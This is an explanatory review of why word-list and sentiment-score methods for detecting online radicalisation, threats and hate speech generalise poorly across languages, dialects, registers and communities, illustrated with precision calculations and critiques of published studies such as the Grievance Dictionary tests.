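# Why lexicon-based and sentiment-based detection of online radicalisation generalises poorly across languages and dialects

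## How word lists and sentiment scores are used to look for radicalisation

Online radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support an extremist cause, at least partly through what they read, watch and write online. Platforms, police forces, schools and researchers look for signs of it in text, and because there is too much to read, they use software for the first sorting. Two of the oldest methods are simple enough to do by hand. One matches the text against a lexicon, a list of words or phrases, sometimes weighted, that are treated as signs of radicalisation. The other applies a sentiment model, which scores how positive or negative a text is. Both depend on words meaning roughly the same thing wherever they appear. Often they do not, so a list or model that does well on one forum can do badly in another language, dialect or subculture.

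### What the software should find

"Radicalisation detection" covers several tasks. The most modest is finding radical content, meaning text that voices a radical stance against a political, social or religious order, whether or not it calls for violence. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, use roughly this definition to label English, French and Arabic posts on a six-level scale, from neutral content to calls for action against others.

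Radicalisation is a change in a person. The European Union defines it as a phased process in which someone embraces an ideology that accepts, uses or condones violence (quoted in *Down the Rabbit Hole*, Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021). *A review of Risk Assessment Tools and Risk Factors Relevant to Terrorism* (2021) reports that official guidance in England and Wales ties the word to support for terrorism and the ideologies of terrorist groups. It also reports the concern that broad definitions could criminalise legitimate opinion. A pacifist who writes in favour of abolishing the monarchy is producing radical content but is not radicalising under either official definition.

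A threat is a statement of intent to do harm, and people who assess threats want to know whether the writer will act. Bullying is repeated aggression against someone who cannot easily defend themselves. Each message may be trivial because the harm comes from the repetition and the imbalance of power. Hate speech, in the United Nations' definition, attacks people or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. It doesn't require a political programme, and many people who shout slurs belong to no movement. A recruiting pamphlet may contain no hate speech at all. Much of the best evidence on word lists concerns hate speech, so it bears on radicalisation only indirectly.

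Govers and colleagues reviewed 51 studies from 2015 to 2021 and found that researchers mostly treated extremism and radicalisation as synonyms, and both as hate speech linked to an organisation. About 69% of the studies classified a single post at a time. Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pathways to Radicalisation* that radicalisation unfolds over time, across posts, videos and friendships, and that labelling individual posts obscures this. They are right in the strict sense of the word, because a program that scores one post can at best find radical content. Following a person for months might come closer to detecting radicalisation, but mistakes would do more harm. Fernandez and Alani point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism* that wrongly labelling a user may put an innocent person under surveillance.

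The choice of definition changes what a system finds. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) gave several language models three definitions of extremism and the same 200,000 English documents. One model, Gemma 4, flagged 301 documents under a definition based on hostility between an in-group and an out-group, 205 under a list of anti-democratic traits, and 195 under the British government's definition. An older model, Qwen 2.5, flagged 373, 680 and 519 under the same three definitions, so their order from broadest to narrowest also depended on the model. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and a second model had confirmed, and judged ten of them extremist.

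Human raters disagree as well. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For radicalisation level, raters in the study by Riabi and colleagues reached 0.50 on French posts and 0.26 on English ones. The lower English score may be partly because the two linguists who re-rated the posts were native French speakers, though fluent in English.

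### Scoring by word list

A lexicon starts from seed words, which experts, internet users or students can supply. Internet users contribute terms to Hatebase, a database of hate terms in 95 languages. According to the Psychonomic Society's *identifying threatening language*, 13 PhD students supplied the 1,951 seeds for the Grievance Dictionary, a word list for threat assessment. Seeds can also come from documents. Mothe, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Instruments and Tools to Identify Radical Textual Content*, built a tool for European police forces that extracts characteristic phrases from texts an investigator supplies.

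Developers then extend the list using software that proposes words found in similar contexts to the seeds, and a person keeps or rejects each one. Developers also combine existing lists. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, merged nine abuse lexicons into 21,263 entries and reduced these to 6,696 dictionary headwords. Of those, 2,503 passed a filter that required at least one derogatory sense and at least one neutral one, so a plain list cannot separate the harmful and harmless uses of more than a third of the headwords.

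Scoring is the last step, and there are three common ways to do it. An invented remark by a football fan can illustrate all three: "Brother, our attack was killing them all through the second half." The Islamist lexicon in the police tool contains *brother*, *attack* and *killing*.

The simplest rule flags any text with a match, so it flags the fan's remark. A second rule scores a text by its matches as a share of all words. The remark has three matches in eleven words, so it scores 0.27. In Mothe and colleagues' worked example, a tweet attributed to a terrorism suspect scores 0.05, because two of its 39 words, *killing* and *brother*, are matches. A long test document in which *war* occurs 20 times and *army* 18 times scores 0.03. The fan's remark therefore ranks as by far the most radical of the three texts, mainly because it is short.

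The third rule averages weights. An analyst gives each entry a value between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies each weight by the number of times the entry occurs, adds the products and divides by the number of matches. If the fan's three words carried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the remark would score 0.5. The score no longer depends on the text's length, but a single match can now determine the score of a whole document. In the tables of *Instruments and Tools to Identify Radical Textual Content*, the suspect's tweet scores 0.6 from one phrase. The designers partly guard against this by also reporting the share of the text that the matched phrases fill (7.69% for that tweet). They also weight mostly whole phrases. None of those in the published extract occurs in the football remark, so it would score zero, but a list of long phrases also misses the same thought expressed in other words.

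Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is the best-known program of the second kind. It sorts more than 12,000 words and phrases into over 100 categories, such as anger and power, and reports each category as a percentage of the text. Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, discuss the word *mad*, which LIWC counts as anger even in "I'm mad happy". LIWC's makers reply that such errors matter less in large samples, because a cheerful writer will use other cheerful words too. That is reasonable for random errors, but if a whole community uses *mad* to mean "very", analysing more of its text will not remove the error.

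### Scoring by sentiment

Sentiment scoring by word list uses the same arithmetic with different weights. In SO-CAL, an early system described in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), each word has a score from −5 to +5. Words like *very* strengthen a neighbour's score, words like *slightly* weaken it, and the program adds up the results. The weights in VADER, a widely used list for social media, come from ten raters who scored words from −4 to +4. The finished list has 7,517 entries, according to sentibank, an archive of such lists. VADER adds the scores, adjusts them by rule and scales the total *s* to between −1 and +1 using the formula *s*/√(*s*² + 15). Its documentation, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, defines scores between −0.5 and +0.5 as neutral.

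If such a list gives *attack* −2, *killing* −3 and every other word in the football remark zero, the total is −5 and the final score is −5/√40, or −0.79. The program therefore rates the remark strongly negative, even though the fan is delighted.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative. It works out which patterns of words go with each label, instead of using weights set by hand. If the training texts included enough talk about sport, a classifier might well label the football remark correctly and give "positive" a probability of, say, 0.7. *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026) applies such a classifier, trained on a 2017 collection of tweets, to Facebook posts from the Israel–Hamas war, so the posts differed from the training data in platform, period and subject.

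A sentiment score can be right about the mood of a text and still be no help to an investigator, because negativity is only a proxy for radicalisation. Grief and most war reporting are negative, while recruiters can be warm. *Triggered* (2026) compares the white supremacist forum Stormfront with Reddit's news section and a forum for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Of the three, Stormfront had the most positive sentiment and the most joy. Researchers therefore tend to combine sentiment with a keyword filter that first picks out the topic, or with a record of each author over time. The SIRA algorithm, for example, ranks forum members by how negatively, how often and for how long they write.

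### Language, dialect, register and in-group language

The football remark is in ordinary English, but both methods fail on it because of its register, the style of language that suits a setting, such as formal, joking, devotional or crude. Registers differ between collections of text as well as within them. The raters of Riabi and colleagues found the English posts far cruder and more violent in tone than the French ones, so a threshold fitted to one set would not suit the other. A list of Islamist terms can easily flag devotional language as extremist, which is why Mothe and colleagues mark phrases such as "allah willing" as neutral.

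A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or community shares, with its own words, grammar and usage. In-group language is narrower, consisting of words or uses that mark membership of a community and that outsiders often misread. Klein and Golbeck (2024), in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, had to build a separate word list for incel forums because their members use an evolving in-group vocabulary.

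These differences produce different errors. An English word list usually finds nothing in Arabic posts, so the user can see that something is wrong. The same list still finds matches in an unfamiliar dialect or register of English, and the scores look as plausible as before.

### Measuring the errors

Four figures describe how well a detector does. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all texts that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and it follows from the other three:

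precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The numerator is the number of harmful texts that the system flags, and the denominator adds the harmless ones it flags by mistake. If 1,000 of a million posts are harmful, a list with a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 800 harmful posts and 49,950 harmless ones, so its precision is 1.6%. On an extremist forum where a tenth of the posts are harmful, the same list would have a precision of 64%. On a test set that is half harmful, it would reach 94%, so a list can have high precision on balanced data and very low precision in use. Balanced test sets are common. Fernandez and Alani describe one study that used 566 accounts that supported Islamic State and 566 that opposed it.

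Applying the same method to a new community can change all three inputs at once. If local usage doubled the false positive rate to 10% and raised the miss rate to 50%, precision on the million posts would fall from 1.6% to 0.5%.

What a word list is meant to detect matters as much. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had people label about 25,000 tweets containing terms from the Hatebase word list. The majority label was hate speech for 5% of the tweets and merely offensive for 76%. The list's precision was 5% for hate speech and 81% for anything hateful or offensive. Franzese and colleagues wrongly cite the 76% as a false positive rate. Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the study could not show what share of all harmless tweets the list would flag.

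It also could not show the miss rate, because measuring that requires reading the texts the system did not flag. When harmful texts are rare, that means reading an enormous number of harmless ones. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave up trying to measure it and presented their count of extremist documents as a minimum.

### Why the methods spread, and the case for them

From the mid-2000s, social media users produced more text than any staff could read, and counting words was a way to analyse it that took little effort. Fernandez and Alani describe an early example, a 2009 study of a YouTube group whose stated purpose was to convert infidels. The researchers collected 135,000 comments, counted the most frequent terms and ran sentiment analysis on comments that contained chosen keywords. The group turned out to be mostly discussing religion.

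Lexicons need no labelled training data, and their results are easy to explain. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) argues that where detection may lead to punishment, people should have the right to see why a system flagged them and to rebut errors. The police tool highlights every matched phrase so that the investigator can disagree with the score. Neural classifiers don't provide explanations this clear. However, the advantage depends on the owner publishing the word list, and a highlighted word shows only what matched, not what the writer meant.

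Defenders also see lexicons as a way to sort material for human readers. In the example above, a reader who works through the flagged posts finds one harmful post in every 63, compared with one in every 1,000 at random, although a precision of 1.6% would not justify action against anyone. Talat and colleagues add that reading extremist material takes a psychological toll, so any reduction in the amount people have to read has value. *Lexical Patterns in (Non-)Violent Extremist Content Online* reports that themes such as soldiers and weaponry distinguished violent jihadist videos from those of non-violent Salafists, who follow a puritanical form of Islam, but still recommends that people check the context.

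How much labour this saves is debatable. Hunter and Grant manually checked LIWC's coding of posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum. Precision was as low as 49.6% for some categories, and for some the program found only 41.7% of the relevant words. These figures measure how accurately LIWC categorised words, which is easier than detecting radicalisation. Hunter and Grant conclude that an analyst could correct the output, but that doing so would take up much of the time the program was meant to save.

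## What linguistics predicts about moving a word list to a new community

The errors that Hunter and Grant corrected by hand came from one English-language forum. Linguistics gives reasons to expect different errors, and often more of them, when a word list is used in another community. The list contains forms, meaning spellings and phrases that a program can match. Harm lies in the function of an utterance, which is linguists' term for what a writer does with those forms, such as threatening, recruiting or humiliating someone. Communities differ in which forms they use for which functions, so a list that works in one may not work in another.

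### Form and function

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, illustrate the gap between wording and harm with the invented message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is an attempt to isolate a child if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if the child's older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. Any score computed from the words alone must be the same in both cases. The same problem arises with recruitment messages, since "join us on Friday" could come from a militia or a choir.

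Quotation causes a similar problem. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using a word from mentioning it. A moderator who reports deleting a hateful comment may repeat the comment, and a word-matching program will flag the moderator. Some slurs are also reclaimed, meaning that members of the targeted group use them as neutral or friendly terms. *Queer*, for example, can be an insult from a stranger and a self-description from a gay activist. *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining classifiers' decisions, concludes that highlighting the word behind a flag is not enough, because the word may be quoted, reclaimed or specific to a dialect.

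Sabadin and colleagues go further and argue that detectors should look for functions, such as requests for secrecy or demands for payment, because these recur in every language even though their wording differs. All three authors have ties to a company that develops such detectors. They did not test whether these detectors work better than word lists, though their criticism of word lists could be right even if they don't.

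### A word's weight as evidence

The argument can be made exact. The evidential weight of a word is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of harmful texts that contain the word / share of harmless texts that contain it

Multiplying the odds that a text is harmful by this ratio gives the odds for a text that contains the word. A ratio of 1 means the word doesn't change the odds.

The table gives an invented example of the same one-word list applied to three communities. Each community produces ten million posts, of which 1,000 are threats, a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

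| | Community A | Community B | Community C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that contain the word | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Harmless posts that contain it | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Threats flagged | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,999 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Chance that a flagged post is a threat | 2% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

A moderator in A reads about 51 flagged posts for each threat, and one in B reads about 5,000, even though the list catches the same share of threats in both. A developer who tested the list only on known threats would get the same result in A and B and might conclude that it had transferred perfectly.

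Fixed weights assume that each word's likelihood ratio, its frequency under one label divided by its frequency under the other, does not change. *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification* (Eisenstein, 2016) examines a simpler rule, which takes two opposed lists, such as positive and negative words, and gives a text the label whose list has more matches. It proves that this is the best available rule under demanding assumptions. Words must occur independently of one another once the label is known, both labels must be equally common, and words on neither list must be equally frequent under both. The two lists must also make up equal shares of ordinary text. Every listed word must have the same likelihood ratio, (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), where γ runs from 0 for useless lists to 1 for perfect ones. At a γ of 0.5, each listed word is three times as frequent in texts with its own label as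 in texts with the other.

Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct label is roughly the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z* = γ√(2*Ns*), where *N* is the number of words in the text and *s* is the share of ordinary text that each list covers. For a 100-word text and lists that each cover 5% of ordinary text, a γ of 0.5 gives about 94% accuracy. If γ fell to 0.25 in a new community, accuracy would fall to about 79%. Adding words to the list would not reliably restore accuracy, because it raises *s* but usually lowers the average γ.

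The formula implies that longer texts are easier to classify, but in all four of Eisenstein's sentiment datasets they were harder. This suggests that the assumptions are false even before a list is moved to a new community. Weighted lists drop the assumption that all words are equally predictive, but each weight is still a constant set for one community.

Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, measured how much words' sentiment scores vary within English. They built a separate sentiment list for each of 250 large Reddit forums from a year of comments. Their program linked words that occur in similar contexts, then spread scores through the links from a few seed words such as *love* and *hate*. *Soft* scored positive in a forum for women's perspectives and negative in a sports forum, while *crazy* and *insane* were negative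 only in the women's forum.

Hamilton and colleagues also compared how pairs of forums ranked their most emotional shared words, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The women's forum scored 0.41 with the sports forum and 0.58 with a men's forum, even though members of the women's and men's forums often quarrelled. This is only one comparison, and the scores come from a program's inferences, not from readers' ratings, but it suggests that shared subject matter may matter more than shared opinions in whether a sentiment list transfers. If so, a list fitted to an extremist forum could also fit its opponents quite well, making it harder to tell the two groups apart.

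### Why harmless texts contain listed words

Community B differs from A only in its harmless posts, which can happen in many ways in ordinary language. The simplest is that a word has several senses. Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020), in *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, searched Arabic tweets for phrases such as "I kill you". One of the ten most frequent matches can mean either "I hit you" or "I give you".

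Religious vocabulary is another source of harmless matches. The Grievance Dictionary, a word list for threat assessment, includes *prayer* in its category *god* (van der Vegt, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025, *Translating the Grievance Dictionary*). A devout community will tend to score higher on that category than a secular one, whatever its members intend. Arabic-speaking mourners may call a relative who died in an air raid or an accident *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", and recruiters use the same word for suicide attackers.

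People often use taboo words as interjections or for emphasis. Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Taboo language across the globe*, summarise earlier research showing that speakers hardly ever mean swear words literally, and that swearing can strengthen a group or make people laugh. The acceptability of swearing varies even within one language. The University of Queensland's *Global study finds Australians are third most prolific swearers* (2025) reports that Australia's tourism agency used the phrase "bloody hell" in a global advertising campaign. Canada banned the advert, Britain kept it off television and billboards, and Singapore censored it. An Australian road safety campaign has called drink-drivers "bloody idiots" since the 1980s. A word list that treats *bloody* as a sign of hostility would therefore flag government advice.

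People often use violent words as hyperbole. In the tweets that Alshehri and colleagues collected, fans of rival teams used verbs such as "slaughter" to describe wins and losses. How common this is depends on what a community discusses, so a word list that works on a political forum may be useless during a cup final.

Banter is harder because its form is openly hostile. Linguists use the term mock impoliteness for insults that speaker and listener both understand as friendly. Such insults can signal closeness, since only people on good terms can safely say them. Griffith University describes one variety, jocular mockery, as "insulting but not meaning offence". It reports research in which Australians tended to make fun of people within ten seconds of meeting them, and notes the same habit among Scots, Irish people, New Zealanders and some English people. Drag queens practise it too, partly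 to cope with hostility. A school looking for bullying can therefore find more insults in an exchange between close friends than in a real campaign of exclusion. Taylor (2015) studied the opposite, mock politeness, in which polite wording carries an insult, using about 96 million words from a British and an Italian forum. A sentiment list would tend to score such remarks as pleasant.

### Why harmful texts lack listed words

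A list also fails when people make the same threat in forms it does not contain, as in Community C. This happens partly because speakers keep building new words. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* describes a search of 1.7 billion words of online English from 20 regions, which found 597 forms of swear words, 201 of them variants of a single word. The preferred forms differed by country, with the Irish favouring *feck*. A list of variants collected in one country would miss some of those used in another.

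Inflection multiplies word forms in a more orderly way. Arabic can put the subject, verb and object of "I kill you" into one word. Alshehri and colleagues began with 57 verbs of physical harm and ended with 286 phrases, even though they kept only direct threats from "I" or "we" to "you". A program that matched only the 57 dictionary forms would miss almost all of these phrases. Dialects also differ in spelling. Egyptians, for example, may write the verb for "kill" with a different first letter from the standard one.

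A word list can fail completely when the text is in a different script. Many people write Hindi informally in Latin letters, and when Sabadin and colleagues ran a Hindi list in the native Devanagari script over Latin-letter sentences, it matched nothing. Code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages or varieties in one conversation or sentence, produces partial matches, which can be worse than none. In the invented Hindi-English sentence "usko kill mat karo" ("don't kill him"), an English list matches *kill*, but an English program will either ignore *mat*, the word that reverses the meaning, or mistake it for the English noun.

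Words can become more positive or more negative over time. Hamilton and colleagues applied their method to 150 years of American English and found that more than 5% of positive or negative words had switched to the opposite sentiment. Over a quarter of all words changed category if moves to and from neutral are included. *Terrific* used to mean frightening and now means excellent, and *sorry* went from describing misery to being a routine apology. Those shifts took generations, but slang in a small online community can change much faster, as Klein and Golbeck noted of incel forums.

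### Measurement invariance and translation

To move safely to a new community, a word list needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group where it is used. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) defines it as keeping a consistent scale across time, groups or contexts, and warns that it is difficult to establish for text because language evolves.

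Researchers usually test whether a questionnaire works the same way across groups in stages. They first check that the same items belong together in each group, then that each item rises equally steeply with the underlying trait. Finally, they check that people with the same level of the trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. This last condition matters most for detection because using a single threshold for everyone depends on it. A harmless writer in Community B uses the listed word a hundred times as often as one in Community A, so the two get very different scores.

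Translating a list does not solve this, because a translator can check that two words have the same meaning, but a dictionary doesn't show how often harmless people use them. Van der Vegt and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 5,513 terms from the Grievance Dictionary into Dutch, German and Italian. The work was careful by the usual standards of translation, with native speakers accepting between 91% and 99% of the translations and correcting most of the rest.

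The team then used Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 means perfect consistency, to measure how closely the frequencies of the words in each category vary together across texts. For the category *threat*, the English original scored 0.30, the Dutch version 0.33, the German 0.20 and the Italian 0.07. Dictionaries usually score low on this measure, because a writer who has used one threatening word has little reason to use all its synonyms. Even so, a score of 0.07 is weak evidence that the Italian words all measure the same thing.

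Part of the gap probably comes from the test texts. The Dutch texts averaged about 250 words in one collection and 1,400 in the other, while the Italian ones were tweets and Reddit comments of around 30 words, which gives related words little chance to occur together. The study therefore does not show that Italian is especially hard. Neither the accuracy of the translations nor the higher Dutch figure is enough to establish invariance. Consistency among the words on a list is only the first stage, and van der Vegt and colleagues did not test whether any of the translations could identify real threats.

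Dictionaries can also cover one language less fully than another. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), a study of language and depression, found that LIWC's dictionaries recognised about 96% of the words in two collections of English interviews but only 72% to 83% in three Chinese collections, and it advises caution in comparing the languages. If a program cannot recognise a quarter of what someone wrote, a low percentage of angry words may reflect the gaps in its dictionary.

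### One cause, two kinds of error

*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) calls false alarms and misses "two sides of the same coin", though developers often treat them separately. Programs that associate abuse with slurs and profanity wrongly flag harmless swearing and miss implicit hate, meaning hateful statements that contain no slur, profanity or open insult. The same two errors occur across whole populations in the invented communities. Readers in B are overwhelmed by false alarms because harmless people there use the listed word, and readers in C miss 999 threats out of 1,000 because the people making threats there almost never use it.

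This is why reducing one error can worsen the other. Deleting the word from the list would spare moderators in B about a million flagged posts, but they would lose the only 200 threats the list catches. Reporting only one error is also misleading. A list that matches nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so by that measure the community it serves worst appears to be treated most fairly.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and misses tend to affect the same people, those whose speech developers know least well. There is little direct evidence for this, because research on false alarms mostly covers dialects of English, while research on misses mostly covers languages with little training data. They acknowledge that they largely infer the link from the shared cause, although one system in their eleven-language hate speech test did badly on both kinds of error in Arabic.

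### Are some threats worded alike everywhere?

Threats of violence may use similar words in every community, which would help a word list transfer. The best evidence for this comes from *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues labelled 30,000 posts from Reddit, an incel forum and Parler, a right-wing microblogging site, and compared them with an older collection of YouTube comments. Their classifier used only word counts, so it was close to a weighted list. On test sets that were half violent, it reached 72.3% accuracy when trained on their posts and tested on the YouTube comments, and 68.0% in the other direction. Classifiers trained and tested on the same collection reached 82.2% on YouTube and 73.6% on the new posts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the linguistic markers of violence are "sufficiently universal" for detection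 across platforms.

The signal is real but weak. Judging by the published scores, a flag from the classifier trained on YouTube multiplies the odds that a post is violent by between 1.7 and 4.4. Only 0.81% of the 30,000 posts were violent, so between about 1% and 4% of flagged posts would be violent. The comparison was between platforms, all in English, so it cannot show that threats are alike across languages. Even in English, the classifiers often missed culturally specific references to violence.

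Sulpizio and colleagues provide some support from a wider range of countries. They asked 1,046 people in 17 countries to write down every taboo word they could think of, and variants of one insult were among the ten most common answers in all 18 samples. But people can agree on which words are taboo and still use them for different purposes.

The objection also has a logical gap because it concerns only the wording of threats, which determines the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Threats in communities A and B contain the word equally often, but the list still fails in B because harmless people use the word more often there than in A.

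The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concerns a Facebook post from July 2022 whose caption included the words "marg bar Khamenei", aimed at Iran's Supreme Leader. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "down with Khamenei". A human moderator removed the post as a threat, and the user could not post for seven days. The Board, which reviews decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, overturned the removal and found that no universal rule for "death to" slogans was possible. The same Persian words could be a credible threat if applied to the novelist Salman Rushdie, who had faced a religious edict calling for his death and attempts on his life. The Board also noted that English speakers do not generally use "death to" as political rhetoric. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*,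 Meta accepts the Board's guidance for Iran but says its ability to know anyone's intent is limited.

Narrower phrases do better. Alshehri and colleagues dropped third-person phrases, such as "he kills him", after finding that they were almost never real threats, and kept only those from "I" or "we" to "you". Two of them then read 5,011 matching tweets and judged 1,375 (27%) to be threats. They had agreed to count sporting threats and those with friendly emojis as harmless, and ambiguous one-word threats as dangerous, so other readers might get a different figure.

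A precision of 27% would be too low to justify automatic punishment, but it is far better than the 2% in Community A. If 1 in 10,000 Arabic tweets were a threat, that precision would imply a likelihood ratio of about 3,800. So the objection has some force for explicit, first-person threats, provided that someone knows how local people phrase them. Of the 57 verbs the phrases are built from, 50 belong to Gulf Arabic but only 30 belong to Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety an outside developer would most likely start with.

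## Word lists tested on the writing of known extremists

Anyone who wants exact threat phrases, like those Alshehri and colleagues used, has to gather them separately for each dialect. The Grievance Dictionary, the English word list for threat assessment, is broader, counting ordinary words for subjects and states of mind such as weaponry, honour and desperation. In *The Grievance Dictionary*, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) tested it on manifestos by terrorists who had acted alone, so their results bear directly on violent extremism.

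### Building the dictionary

The work began with a survey of 21 professionals who had assessed threats for an average of 16 years. They described what they would look for in a text to judge whether its writer would act on a threat. The lead author sorted the answers into 79 categories and kept 22 that a word list could plausibly capture, so even in English the list covers only part of what experts look for. It includes *weaponry* but leaves out mentions of a target, because targets differ from case to case, and signs such as unusual grammar or the number of messages.

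Software expanded the PhD students' list of seed words by adding synonyms and, for each seed, the ten words that occur in the most similar contexts, which produced 24,322 candidates. The team then recruited 2,318 native English speakers online to score from 0 to 10 how well words fitted their categories. After the team removed words that most raters did not know and merged those with the same stem, 20,502 entries remained. The tests used only the 3,643 that averaged 7 or higher.

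The raters judged only what the words mean, not how often harmless people use them. The seed words also came from students with no known violent intentions, a limitation the developers acknowledge.

The developers chose general vocabulary partly so that the list would cover every kind of extremism and not need constant updating. *The Angry Echo Chamber*, a study of incel forums, uses a narrower dictionary of 174 words, made up of verbs for violent acts, names of weapons and incels' own dehumanising terms for outsiders. The incel terms probably identify the community much better than *kill* does, but they are of little use elsewhere.

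Van der Vegt and colleagues measured the list's internal consistency on novels, film reviews, Reddit posts and texts from deception experiments. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.15 for *grievance* to 0.41 for *soldier*. In the journal version of *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2021), the average was 0.26. Psychologists usually expect at least 0.70 from a questionnaire, but LIWC averages only 0.34. *The Angry Echo Chamber* cites a much higher 0.82 for LIWC's anger list, but that was calculated only from whether each word appears in a text, so it is not comparable with the 0.34.

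### Four tests in English

The developers cut 22 manifestos into 4,572 extracts of about 100 words. In the first two tests, they compared these with 680,792 neutral posts from blogs and forums and with 461,950 posts from Stormfront. The third test compared 789 abusive texts aimed at politicians with 789 harmless stream-of-consciousness essays by the same people. In each test, they trained a classifier on the texts' scores in the dictionary's 22 categories, in 55 LIWC categories, or in both. For the fourth test, they trained it to distinguish manifestos from neutral posts, then used it to distinguish 500 Stormfront posts from 500 neutral forum posts.

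The table gives the results in the 2020 preprint. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Test | Accuracy, dictionary alone | Accuracy, dictionary and LIWC | Precision, dictionary alone | Precision, dictionary and LIWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos against neutral posts | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Manifestos against Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
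| Abuse against essays | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Trained on manifestos, tested on Stormfront | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

### Why most of the flags were wrong

A classifier can be 99% accurate even when fewer than half of its flags are right, because the other posts far outnumber the manifesto extracts. In the first test, the combined classifier found 98% of the manifesto extracts (a recall of 0.98) and left 99% of the neutral posts unflagged (a specificity of 0.99). Over the full collections, those rates give about 4,480 correct flags and 6,808 false ones, a precision of 40%. Rounding in the published rates can account for the difference from the 43% in the table. The same calculation for Stormfront gives 4,526 correct flags and 18,478 false ones, a precision of 20%, which matches the table.

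Yet the developers say in the preprint that they repeatedly drew random samples of 4,572 posts from the larger collection, to match the number of manifesto extracts. On samples of equal size, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 0.99 in the first test and 0.96 in the second. They most likely trained the classifier on balanced samples but calculated its precision over the full collections.

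The third test, with 789 texts on each side, has high precision, as this explanation predicts. Precision is also high in the journal version's balanced tests, where the dictionary and LIWC together reach 0.99 against both neutral posts and Stormfront. The developers had also switched to other kinds of classifier by then, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the explanation than the arithmetic is.

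Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when one group of texts is so much larger than the other. Manifesto extracts make up one text in 150 in the first test, so a program that flagged nothing would be 99.3% accurate. In the Stormfront test, the same program would be 99.0% accurate, higher than the actual classifier's 96%.

True cases are probably far rarer than one in 150 on an ordinary platform. Suppose that one text in 100,000 is a true case and that the classifier keeps its recall of 0.98 and specificity of 0.99. In ten million texts, it would find 98 of the 100 true cases. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless texts (1% of the rest), so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

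Pelzer (2020) notes in *Early Warning?* that police can often tell a real intention from an empty threat only by investigating the person. Pelzer expects that monitoring whole platforms would create hundreds of such investigations a day, and would prefer software that helps officers monitor people they already know to be extremists.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If one text in 100 were a true case, a specificity of 0.99 would make about half of the flags correct. But known extremists probably write more like Stormfront's members than like ordinary bloggers. Against Stormfront, the classifier's false positive rate was 4% instead of 1%, and at that rate only about 20% of the flags would be correct.

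### What the classifiers learned to recognise

The calculations so far depend on the classifier recognising terrorists' writing, but it may be detecting simpler differences in topic and register. Van der Vegt and colleagues concede that people and software can both easily tell a manifesto about planning an attack from a blog post about a hobby. In the journal version, LIWC alone distinguished terrorists' writing from neutral posts with 0.99 accuracy, without any of the categories that the experts had suggested. Its most useful categories included analytic language and a focus on the present, which reflect register more than violence. A manifesto is a long, formal essay, while most forum posts are closer to conversation. A lecture on military history might therefore resemble a manifesto more than a terrorist's own forum posts do.

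The extracts also come from only 22 documents. The journal version describes dividing the extracts, not the manifestos, into training and test sets. A classifier could therefore train on some pages of a manifesto and be tested on others, so it might succeed by recognising an author's favourite subjects. A stricter test would use only manifestos that were left out of the training data entirely.

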